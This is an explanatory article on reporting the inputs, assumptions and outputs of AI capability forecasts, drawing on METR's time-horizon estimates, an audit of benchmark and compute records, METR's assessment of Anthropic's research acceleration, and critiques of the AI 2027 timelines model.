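# How to report assumptions and model outputs in AI forecasts and scenarios

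## The parts of an AI forecast

An AI forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and when. It may give a date (AI will match professional programmers in 2029, for example), a rate of improvement, or a story about what happens once machines do most AI research. People act on such claims. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit one chart of past progress with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, a prospect that reached American front pages in the summer of 2026. A forecast's date rarely shows how much of it comes from observation and how much from the forecaster's choices, so readers have to examine its parts to find out.

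### Common forms

The simplest form of forecast is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster plots past values against time, fits a line and extends it. METR (2026), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, did this for the length of task that AI systems can complete (explained below). That length had doubled every six to seven months, and if the trend continues, it will reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. The method is convenient because the forecaster doesn't need to explain why the trend rises, but without an explanation, the forecaster can't tell when it should speed up or slow down.

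To build a model of mechanisms, the modeller writes equations for the causes of progress, such as computing power and the share of work that AI already does, and solves them for a date. Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy built one to study how fast AI might transform the economy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents it on a website where visitors can enter their own values and see how the results change. A more recent example is the AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A METR researcher has since published a simplified version, according to METR's (2026) February progress report.

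*Modeling Social Systems* (Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues, 2025) separates models by purpose. Exploratory models show what could happen under simple rules, explanatory models describe a proposed real mechanism, and predictive models aim to get future events right. The paper warns that confusing these purposes causes problems. In AI forecasting, people usually misread illustrative models, which are simplified to show how a mechanism works. An illustrative model can show the mechanism well and still be useless for predicting dates.

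In expert judgement, someone who knows the field weighs the evidence and states a belief without using explicit equations. Many such judgements appeared in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland's forecast is easier to use because it contains a number that others can compare with their own, whereas "reasonable chance" could mean 5% to one reader and 40% to another.

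A written scenario describes one possible future in detail, sometimes with an estimate of its probability. The best-known example is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025.

In practice, forecasts combine these forms. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues revised their dates in November, they extrapolated the data in several ways, named a METR report on the AI company Anthropic as the biggest single influence, and then stated what they themselves expected.

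### METR's time horizon

Much AI forecasting now starts from the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, so it succeeds roughly half the time on tasks that take a professional 4 minutes. Human working time measures the task's difficulty, not how long the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

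To get the number, METR starts with a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks under timed conditions and averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no usable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%. Each AI then attempts each task several times, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

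The last stage is a curve. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) sets out an equation that simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. For each AI, METR chooses the values of h and β that bring the curve closest to the recorded passes and fails. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours, the AI should reach 80% success on 4-hour tasks when β is 1, but only on 1-hour tasks when β is 0.5.

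METR's time horizons are statistical estimates, which others can criticise and improve, though METR's own page calls them measurements. Nguyen and Fithian make this point by contrasting them with a reading of carbon dioxide in the air. The estimates depend on the curve fitted to the results, as an experiment in METR's March note shows. METR took the record of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Without the odd failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve dropped more steeply and crossed the 50% line sooner. Other reasonable curves, fitted to the real record, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

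Whether the horizon carries over to everyday work is a separate dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the horizon greatly overstates what AI can do on real research tasks.

### Five kinds of statement

The disagreement over the word "measurement" is about labelling, and five labels cover nearly everything in a forecast.

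A *measurement* is a value observed by a stated procedure. For example, on one of METR's machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 25% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 passed 86%. Anyone with access to the task and both models could repeat the measurement.

A *fitted estimate*, such as the time horizon, is a number obtained by fitting a chosen curve or equation to measurements. Another example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. If the statistical model is right, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies.

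An *assumption* is an input the modeller chooses without deriving it from the data at hand. For example, the AI Futures Model includes a number for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon will be than the one before. METR's January note on the limits of time horizons says there is little data on this, but the modeller still has to pick a value.

A *model output* is what the calculation returns, given its data and assumptions. According to the same note, changing that one number can move the AI Futures Model's date for the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050. Each of those years is a correct output of the model, but is not by itself anyone's opinion about when the coder will arrive.

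An *overall judgement* is what the forecaster believes after weighing the model output against everything else. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises an example from METR's Anthropic report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the company's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

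The judgement of "about twice" and the fitted 1.9 come from the same report and round to the same phrase, but they are different claims. The 1.9 describes the slope of a line through test scores, and anyone who had the scores could check it. The judgement's range of 1.3 to 3 also reflects interviews, internal data and METR's sense of how far to trust the scores, which is presumably why it is wider. Outsiders can't reproduce that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A reader who has only heard "twice as fast" won't know that the figure may be a judgement, and so won't know to ask how reliable METR's judgement is.

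### Parameters, distributions and random draws

A *parameter* is a quantity in a model that must have a value before the model can run. The doubling time of a trend is a parameter, and so are h and β in METR's curve. The value may be a fitted estimate or an assumption, so readers can't tell from the word "parameter" alone how well supported it is.

Forecasters are seldom sure of their parameters, so instead of a single value they often use a *probability distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible value or range of values. The forecast date is then a distribution too, which forecasters usually estimate with the Monte Carlo method. A computer draws a random value for each parameter from its distribution, runs the model, records the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that produce a date in a given year is the model's probability for that year.

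Epoch AI's website summarises 10,000 such draws for Davidson's model. It also offers a second set, which uses a more aggressive distribution for the amount of computing needed to automate all productive tasks. The second set is a reminder that a person chooses the distributions, however many draws the computer makes.

METR obtains its confidence intervals by a related method. It repeatedly draws tasks and attempts at random from its own records and refits the curve. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this gave an interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The width reflects chance in which tasks were tested, but not the additional uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

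Forecasters often summarize a distribution of dates by its median or its mode. The *median* is the date with half the probability before it and half after it. The *mode* is the single most probable date. Suppose eleven draws from a forecast give 2028 three times, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2041 and 2055 once each, and "never" once. The mode is 2028 and the median is 2031. The average is undefined because one draw has no date. Distributions of AI dates are often lopsided like this, since progress cannot arrive before today but could take many decades. So a forecaster who writes "most likely 2028" and one who writes "even odds by 2031" may hold the same view.

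### A date calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the horizon doubles every 4 months. A forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. All three numbers are made up.

The horizon must grow by a factor of 2,000 / 16 = 125. Seven doublings would multiply it by 128, so reaching the threshold takes about 7 doublings, or 28 months at 4 months per doubling. In general, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(threshold / current horizon).

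If the doubling time is 7 months instead of 4, the same 7 doublings take 49 months. If the doubling time stays at 4 months but the threshold rises to 6,000 hours, the horizon needs a little over eight and a half doublings, which take 34 months.

The table labels each number in the first version of the sum. It adds an invented test result at the start and an invented opinion at the end, so that all five kinds appear.

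| Number | Value | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in 8 attempts at one long task | 4 | Measurement |
| Current time horizon | 16 hours | Fitted estimate |
| Doubling time in past data | 4 months | Fitted estimate |
| Doubling time from now on | 4 months | Assumption |
| Threshold | 2,000 hours | Assumption |
| Doublings needed | about 7 | Model output |
| Time until the threshold | 28 months | Model output |
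| What the forecaster actually expects | 36 months | Overall judgement |

The 4 months appears twice because it is used in two ways. It is a fitted estimate of the past rate, but applying it to the next 28 months assumes that rate will hold. Forecasters slip very easily from the estimate to the assumption.

Even the past rate depends on where the fit begins. When METR (2026) released its current task suite in January 2026, it reported a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In the example, these real figures would give waits of about 45, 30 and 20 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

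The 28 months should be labeled a model output that rests on assumptions. The arithmetic is sound, and in a real forecast the 16 hours would rest on many hundreds of test runs (though METR warned in May 2026 that its suite could not give reliable values above 16 hours). But nobody fitted the 2,000 hours to any data. The forecaster picked it because a working year seemed a sensible mark. However good the test data are, the date should carry the weakest label among its inputs. An honest version of the claim is that the wait is 28 months if the horizon keeps doubling every 4 months and if 2,000 hours is the right threshold.

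Some poorly supported inputs have little effect on the answer. If the current horizon were really 8 hours, or 32, the date would move by one doubling, which is 4 months either way. Tripling the threshold added about 6 months, while changing the doubling time added 21 months. Changing a model's inputs to see how much the output moves is called *sensitivity analysis*. Forecasters can use it to find which assumptions most need arguing for, but it doesn't make any of them a measurement.

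### "Reasoning Transparency"

The demand for this kind of labelling goes back to Muehlhauser (2017), whose essay "Reasoning Transparency" described what Open Philanthropy values in the analyses it reads and writes. To help readers judge how far a document should change their minds, Muehlhauser asks writers to open with a summary that links to the fuller arguments and to mark which considerations matter most to the conclusion. He also asks them to state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

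His list of kinds of support ranges from the writer's own detailed analysis, through studies the writer has only skimmed, to vague impressions and general intuitions about how the world works. Writers can express confidence with a word such as "likely", but he suggests giving a probability or an interval when a claim is important enough to justify the effort, partly because readers differ over what a word like "plausible" means. In one of his own AI forecasts, he gave a 70% confidence interval of about 10 to 120 years for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and said in the same sentence that the estimate was unstable.

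The essay's most relevant example for forecasting is Muehlhauser's report on which species are conscious, which gave a probability for each species and a table comparing the species on four factors. He told readers that he had reached the probabilities by intuition, then asked himself what seemed to be driving his intuitions, and filled in the table last. Without this explanation, most readers would suppose that he had computed the probabilities from the factors, and would mistake an overall judgement for a model output.

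The charity evaluator GiveWell published a review of one malaria charity with 125 endnotes. He does not ask everyone to meet that standard, and he thinks that for most analysts it would take more effort than it is worth. Often a few words are enough. For example, he wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" when he reported a claim about sleep trackers without having read the primary studies.

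## Reporting the data that go in

Many of the numbers that forecasters use as data are other people's estimates, and some change when the source issues a new version. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) describes encountering this problem when he tried to relate the computing power used to train AI systems to what those systems can do, and to extend the relationship to future dates. The public records didn't support this without strong extra assumptions, so he published an audit of the records instead.

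### What a benchmark score depends on

Costa begins with an equation for a single benchmark result. Without its subscripts, it reads

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the published score and θ is the system's underlying ability, which nobody observes directly. The function h turns ability into a score, and it differs between benchmarks and between versions of the same benchmark. The score also depends on three choices by the tester: the prompts and agent software around the model (p), the computing power the model may use during the test (r), and the person or program that marks the answers (j). The remaining error is ε.

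Costa uses this equation as a checklist and doesn't fit it to data. When a score rises between two dates, the cause may be a change in θ, the term the forecaster cares about, or in any of the other terms.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shows how h can mislead. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. A forecaster who fitted a line to those three scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, even though METR's time horizons were growing faster than before in those years. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores, so the series also ends early.

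### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa froze his records on 12 August 2026. They cover 62 AI systems, 35 of them open-weight (anyone can download the trained model) and 27 closed. For the relationship he wanted, he needed both a system's *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and that same system's METR time horizon.

| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
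|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With a training-compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

The sample has 43 compute estimates and 26 horizons, but only seven systems have both, and a forecaster can use only those seven to relate compute to horizon. All seven date from before 2026, because no closed system from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate. The data on the relationship therefore end just before the period from which a forecast would have to start.

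Costa thinks the gaps are unlikely to be random, since disclosure depends on the developer and the year. A forecaster who drops the incomplete rows assumes that the undisclosed systems follow the same trend as the disclosed ones. That assumption may be true, but the report should state it.

The record also comes mostly from one source. Costa counted 71 substantive quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Only six came from peer-reviewed publications. METR's horizons all rely on the same tasks, human timings and curve-fitting method, so a mistake in any of these would shift all the horizons together, and adding more horizons would not correct it. Costa measures the concentration by squaring each source's share and adding the squares, which gives 0.542. Dividing 1 by that figure gives 1.85, which means that the record, despite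 having 16 sources, is about as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two sources of equal size.

METR's 73% share depends on whether each system counts once or twice. METR publishes a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 systems, and 52 is twice 26. Costa therefore seems to have counted two events per system, although both horizons come from the same fitted curve. If each system counted once, METR would still supply 26 of 45 events, or 58%.

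These figures describe Costa's sample, not the whole field. He chose the systems partly because they had the records he needed and partly because they were important, and he lists four that he knows he left out. He made these choices alone, but he has published the tables and code so that others can redo the work. He also used only public evidence. The companies may have much fuller records, which could let them make forecasts that outsiders can't.

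### When a benchmark changes version

METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon benchmark with version 1.1 in January 2026. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones. A forecaster with horizons from both versions needs to know how to convert between them.

To find out, Costa fitted a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of the horizons of seven systems that METR had rated on both versions. A slope of 1 would mean that version 1.1 multiplied every horizon by the same factor, which would leave doubling times unchanged. He got a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on version 1.0 therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1, so if one system's horizon is twice another's on version 1.0, it would be about 2.3 times the other's on version 1.1.

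Changing the test can shift forecast dates. METR previously estimated that horizons doubled every 7 months. Dividing by 1.206 gives 5.8 months, even though the AI systems are the same, and the ends of the confidence interval give 6.9 and 5.0 months. A forecaster who plotted old values for early models and new values for recent ones would see progress speed up where the two versions meet, partly because the test changed.

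Seven systems is a small sample. Leaving out any one of them gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275, which is reassuring, but Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact even though they have wide errors. He calculates that a study would need about 31 shared systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the number of systems. Costa also compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, on six systems. When he converted the scores to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), the slope was 0.98, so the two tests seemed to move in step. When he used plain logarithms of the same scores, the slope was 1.98. A forecaster who joins two benchmarks should report the conversion, the scale, and the number of systems used to estimate the conversion.

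### Costa's minimum report

From the audit, Costa draws up six things that anyone publishing a dated forecast should report. In plainer words than his, they are:

1. what exactly the forecast is about, including which systems it covers and which quantity it estimates;
2. the benchmark and its version, how its questions have changed, and how scores convert between versions;
3. the exact model tested, with its agent software, tools, scoring method and computing budget during the test;
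4. how many systems have values for both sides of the relationship, and what the forecaster assumes about the missing ones;
5. where each number came from, which sources depend on each other, and who has replicated the results;
6. a test of the method on past data, with the procedure and the scoring rule fixed beforehand.

How much work this takes depends on the forecast. METR's extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030 plots horizons against release dates, which every released model has, so the fourth item takes one sentence. The second and third items take more because the trend depends on METR's tasks and test conditions. Costa accepts that such a forecast can be useful without compute data, but he objects to forecasters who leave these choices out and present a narrow confidence band as if it covered them.

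### Outside estimates of training compute

When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. One way is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the training run and the chips' average speed during it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged a third of their top speed, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If they averaged half, it took about 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate therefore depends on an assumed speed even with leaked data, and without a leak the chip count and duration are guesses too.

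Another way to fill a gap in the data is to assume that the past trend continued. Each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. But Transformer reports that Epoch AI estimates GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, so an estimate based on the trend would have been far too high.

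In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ operations, and many of them far below. Kaplan's access to internal figures is a good reason to believe the correction, but outsiders can't check it. A ceiling for "most" models also doesn't give a forecaster a value for any particular one. The correction doesn't change Costa's counts, because his sample has no compute estimates for closed systems from 2026.

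Errors in compute estimates change what a forecaster concludes about the causes of progress. Suppose a new model performs as well as an old one would have with 30 times the compute. If outsiders believe the developer used 10 times as much compute, they will attribute the remaining factor of 3 to better algorithms. If the developer used only 3 times as much, better algorithms account for a factor of 10. A forecaster who believes the first figure will expect a chip shortage to slow AI down much more than one who believes the second.

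Todd faced this problem in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* with Mythos, an Anthropic model that looked like a jump in ability. Todd suggested that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain the jump, but there was no reliable public figure to test this. METR later saw Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration. That finding is about the whole trend, so Todd could still be right about Mythos.

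Accurate compute figures would not guarantee a good forecast, because an input can be exact and still predict badly. Kaplan also compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than OpenAI's o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, at 137 against 149. Later stages of training can greatly raise a model's ability without changing its pretraining loss.

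### Anthropic's rate of progress

Other forecasters now use METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate combines calculations from test scores, statements by Anthropic's staff and METR's own judgement. METR had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models are the part of the data closest to measurement. Anthropic combines them into an index, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together, and can put models on one scale even if they took different tests. METR's 1.9 comes from comparing growth rates of Anthropic's index, so it is a fitted estimate based on another fitted estimate.

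METR's figure of 1.9 also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders can't test those models, so they can't reproduce the step from 1.7 to 1.9.

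Whether Anthropic's progress looks twice as fast also depends on the baseline period, and METR acknowledges that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI, whose index follows the best public models from all companies, found that progress had already sped up by 90% in April 2024. A "historical rate" measured from well before that month would combine the slower and faster periods. METR's judgement of "about twice" mostly avoids this problem because its baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and anyone who repeats the figure should include those dates.

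Staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A poll like this measures what employees answered, and each answer is a quick judgement.

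The wording of the question can change such answers by a lot. In METR's May survey of AI users (METR, 2026), respondents said that AI had made their work a median of 3 times as fast but had raised its value only 1.4 to 2 times. The same month, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its small sample and question framing. METR learned more from about 15 interviews with key staff, who said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling of the pace, but hard to interpret.

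METR's overall judgement of "about twice", with a range of 1.3 to 3, covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this judgement, though some disagreed. METR says the estimate could be too high if the index overstates models' abilities by concentrating on checkable tasks, or if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It could be too low if growth has picked up again very recently, or if the index misses some of the models' real-world effects.

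The claim that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is weaker still. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, quote METR's wording as "perhaps ≈80%" and call it a guess. The figure is also ambiguous. If the overall pace of progress has doubled, it could mean that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.8 (adding 80% of the extra speed) or by 1.74 (2 to the power 0.8). Lifland and colleagues used 1.7 to calculate new forecast dates. The gap between the two readings is small compared with METR's range, but it widens to 2.6 versus 2.4 if the overall pace has tripled.

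Anthropic's account of its progress shows how a summary can lose information. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence was accurate about the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic was unsure whether the true figure was below 2.

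The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses the speed of its research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions in METR's reports make its work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but other forecasters then have to take this input on trust, and they should tell their readers so.

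### What to state for each input

For every number that goes into a forecast, the forecaster should give its source, version, date, and error range, say whether it is measured or estimated, and list any other inputs it depends on. The table gives these details for five of the numbers above.

| Input | Source and version | Date | Kind | Error range | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, 12 hours | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | March 2026 | Fitted estimate | 5 to 66 hours | Tasks and human timings shared with all other METR horizons |
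| GPT-4's training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Own calculation from a leak in Transformer | 2025 article | Estimate | Up to 3 × 10²⁵ at a higher chip speed | Assumed chip speed |
| Growth of Anthropic's index, 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, including unreleased models | October 2026 | Fitted estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 | Anthropic's index and the choice of baseline |
| Anthropic's rate of progress, about twice the earlier rate | METR | October 2026 | Overall judgement | 1.3 to 3 | The row above, interviews and redacted data |
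| Share of the acceleration due to AI, 80% | METR | October 2026 | Overall judgement | Very uncertain | The row above |

Forecasters are most likely to leave out the last column. Someone who fed both the 1.9 and the "about twice" into a model as separate evidence would double-count the same benchmark scores. Averaging two independent estimates of equal quality cuts the random error by about 30%, but if the two share all their error, averaging doesn't reduce it. Treating the two figures as independent would therefore give the forecast a narrower range than the evidence supports, even if every number in it had been copied correctly.

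## Assumptions about the shape of the curve

Even with correct inputs, a forecaster needs an equation to project them into the future, and the data seldom determine which one to use. Several curves can fit the past data equally well but give forecasts that differ by years. The best-documented case is the timelines model behind the AI 2027 scenario. Its developers published the code, a critic examined it in detail, and the developers replied and corrected their dates.

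### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) uses two methods to estimate when an AI company would build the first *superhuman coder*. It defines this as an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human research engineer with 5% of its computing budget.

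The time-horizon method extends METR's trend in six steps:

1. Start from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was 10 years of working time, and he gave 80% probability to the range from 1 month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months.
3. Choose the current doubling time. They settled on a median of 4.5 months after weighing METR's 7 months for 2019 to 2025 against 3.5 months since 2024.
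4. Choose how the doubling time changes. Lifland gave 45% to a constant doubling time (exponential growth), 45% to one that shrinks by 10% at each doubling (superexponential growth) and 10% to one that lengthens by 10%. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%.
5. Add about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about 1 month because companies have better models in-house than the public ones METR had tested.
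6. Shorten the wait to allow for AI's own help with research. Lifland assumed that this help multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed.

The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts later, when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland estimated that AI would then need another 18 months to handle well-specified projects lasting about a month. He added 3 months for large codebases, 6 for working without outside feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for speed and cost, and 5.5 for anything he had missed. These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, so in the model they also take less calendar time as AI speeds up research.

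Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch also ran the benchmarks-and-gaps method with their own inputs. The table gives each median, with the 80% range in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | not run |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
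| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall judgements give later dates than the model outputs. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, both groups saw a significant chance that some factor outside the models would greatly slow progress.

### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less. The second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. In total, n doublings take

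4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

If the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 23.5 months, instead of 31.5 with a constant doubling time. The total time for n doublings is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which approaches 45 as n grows but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite at that point.

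The table compares the three shapes, starting from 15 minutes. It leaves out the last two steps of the time-horizon method.

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Months if each takes 4.5 | Months if each is 10% shorter | Months if each is 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 32 hours | 31.5 | 23.5 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 | 71.7 |
| 16 | 16,384 hours | 72 | 36.7 | 161.8 |
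| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 | Never |

Other inputs matter much less on the superexponential curve because of the 45-month limit. Lifland's threshold of 10 working years, or 20,000 hours, is about 83 times Jurkovic's 240 hours. The higher threshold adds 29 months to the wait if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 months on the superexponential curve.

The starting value also matters less on a superexponential curve. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 7.5 minutes, AI would have needed one more doubling to reach Lifland's threshold. At a constant rate, that doubling would take 4.5 months. On the superexponential curve, the extra doubling comes at the end, where doublings are shortest, so it delays the threshold by about three and a half weeks.

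titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, reports a more extreme test. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. With constant doublings, such a change would add more than 13 years to the wait for Lifland's threshold, but on the superexponential curve it adds 8 months.

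AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* treats a doubling time as belonging to a level of ability rather than a date. If AI's time horizon takes 4.5 months to double from 15 minutes to 30, it should take longer, 5 months, to double from 7.5 to 15. Starting at 7.5 minutes instead of 15 then adds a doubling at the beginning and moves the rest of the curve 5 months later. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling. But the code let users change one without the other, and Lifland added a related warning only in a May 2025 update.

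### The reasons for the curve

titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist, who published the critique in June 2025. The write-up of the model described the superexponential curve in a sentence and gave no equation, so titotal derived one. With t in months, it is

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

When t passes 45, the number in brackets turns negative and the formula no longer gives a meaningful horizon. titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030 and got a complex number. titotal accepts that an equation can work well near the data and still fail far from them, but then the forecaster needs a good reason to use it between the data and the point where it fails.

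The write-up gave several reasons, two of which the authors have since dropped. One was the recent fall in METR's doubling time from 7 months to 3.5. titotal replied that this could be a temporary jump or a move to a faster constant rate, and the authors agree that it is weak evidence. The other was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this suggests slower growth, because if older models waited longer for release, the real gaps between models were longer than the release dates imply.

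A third reason was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Elsewhere on the AI 2027 website, titotal found an estimate that the step from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as the step from an hour to a week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the 10% rate matches the intuition. But titotal doubts that the intuition carries over to language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

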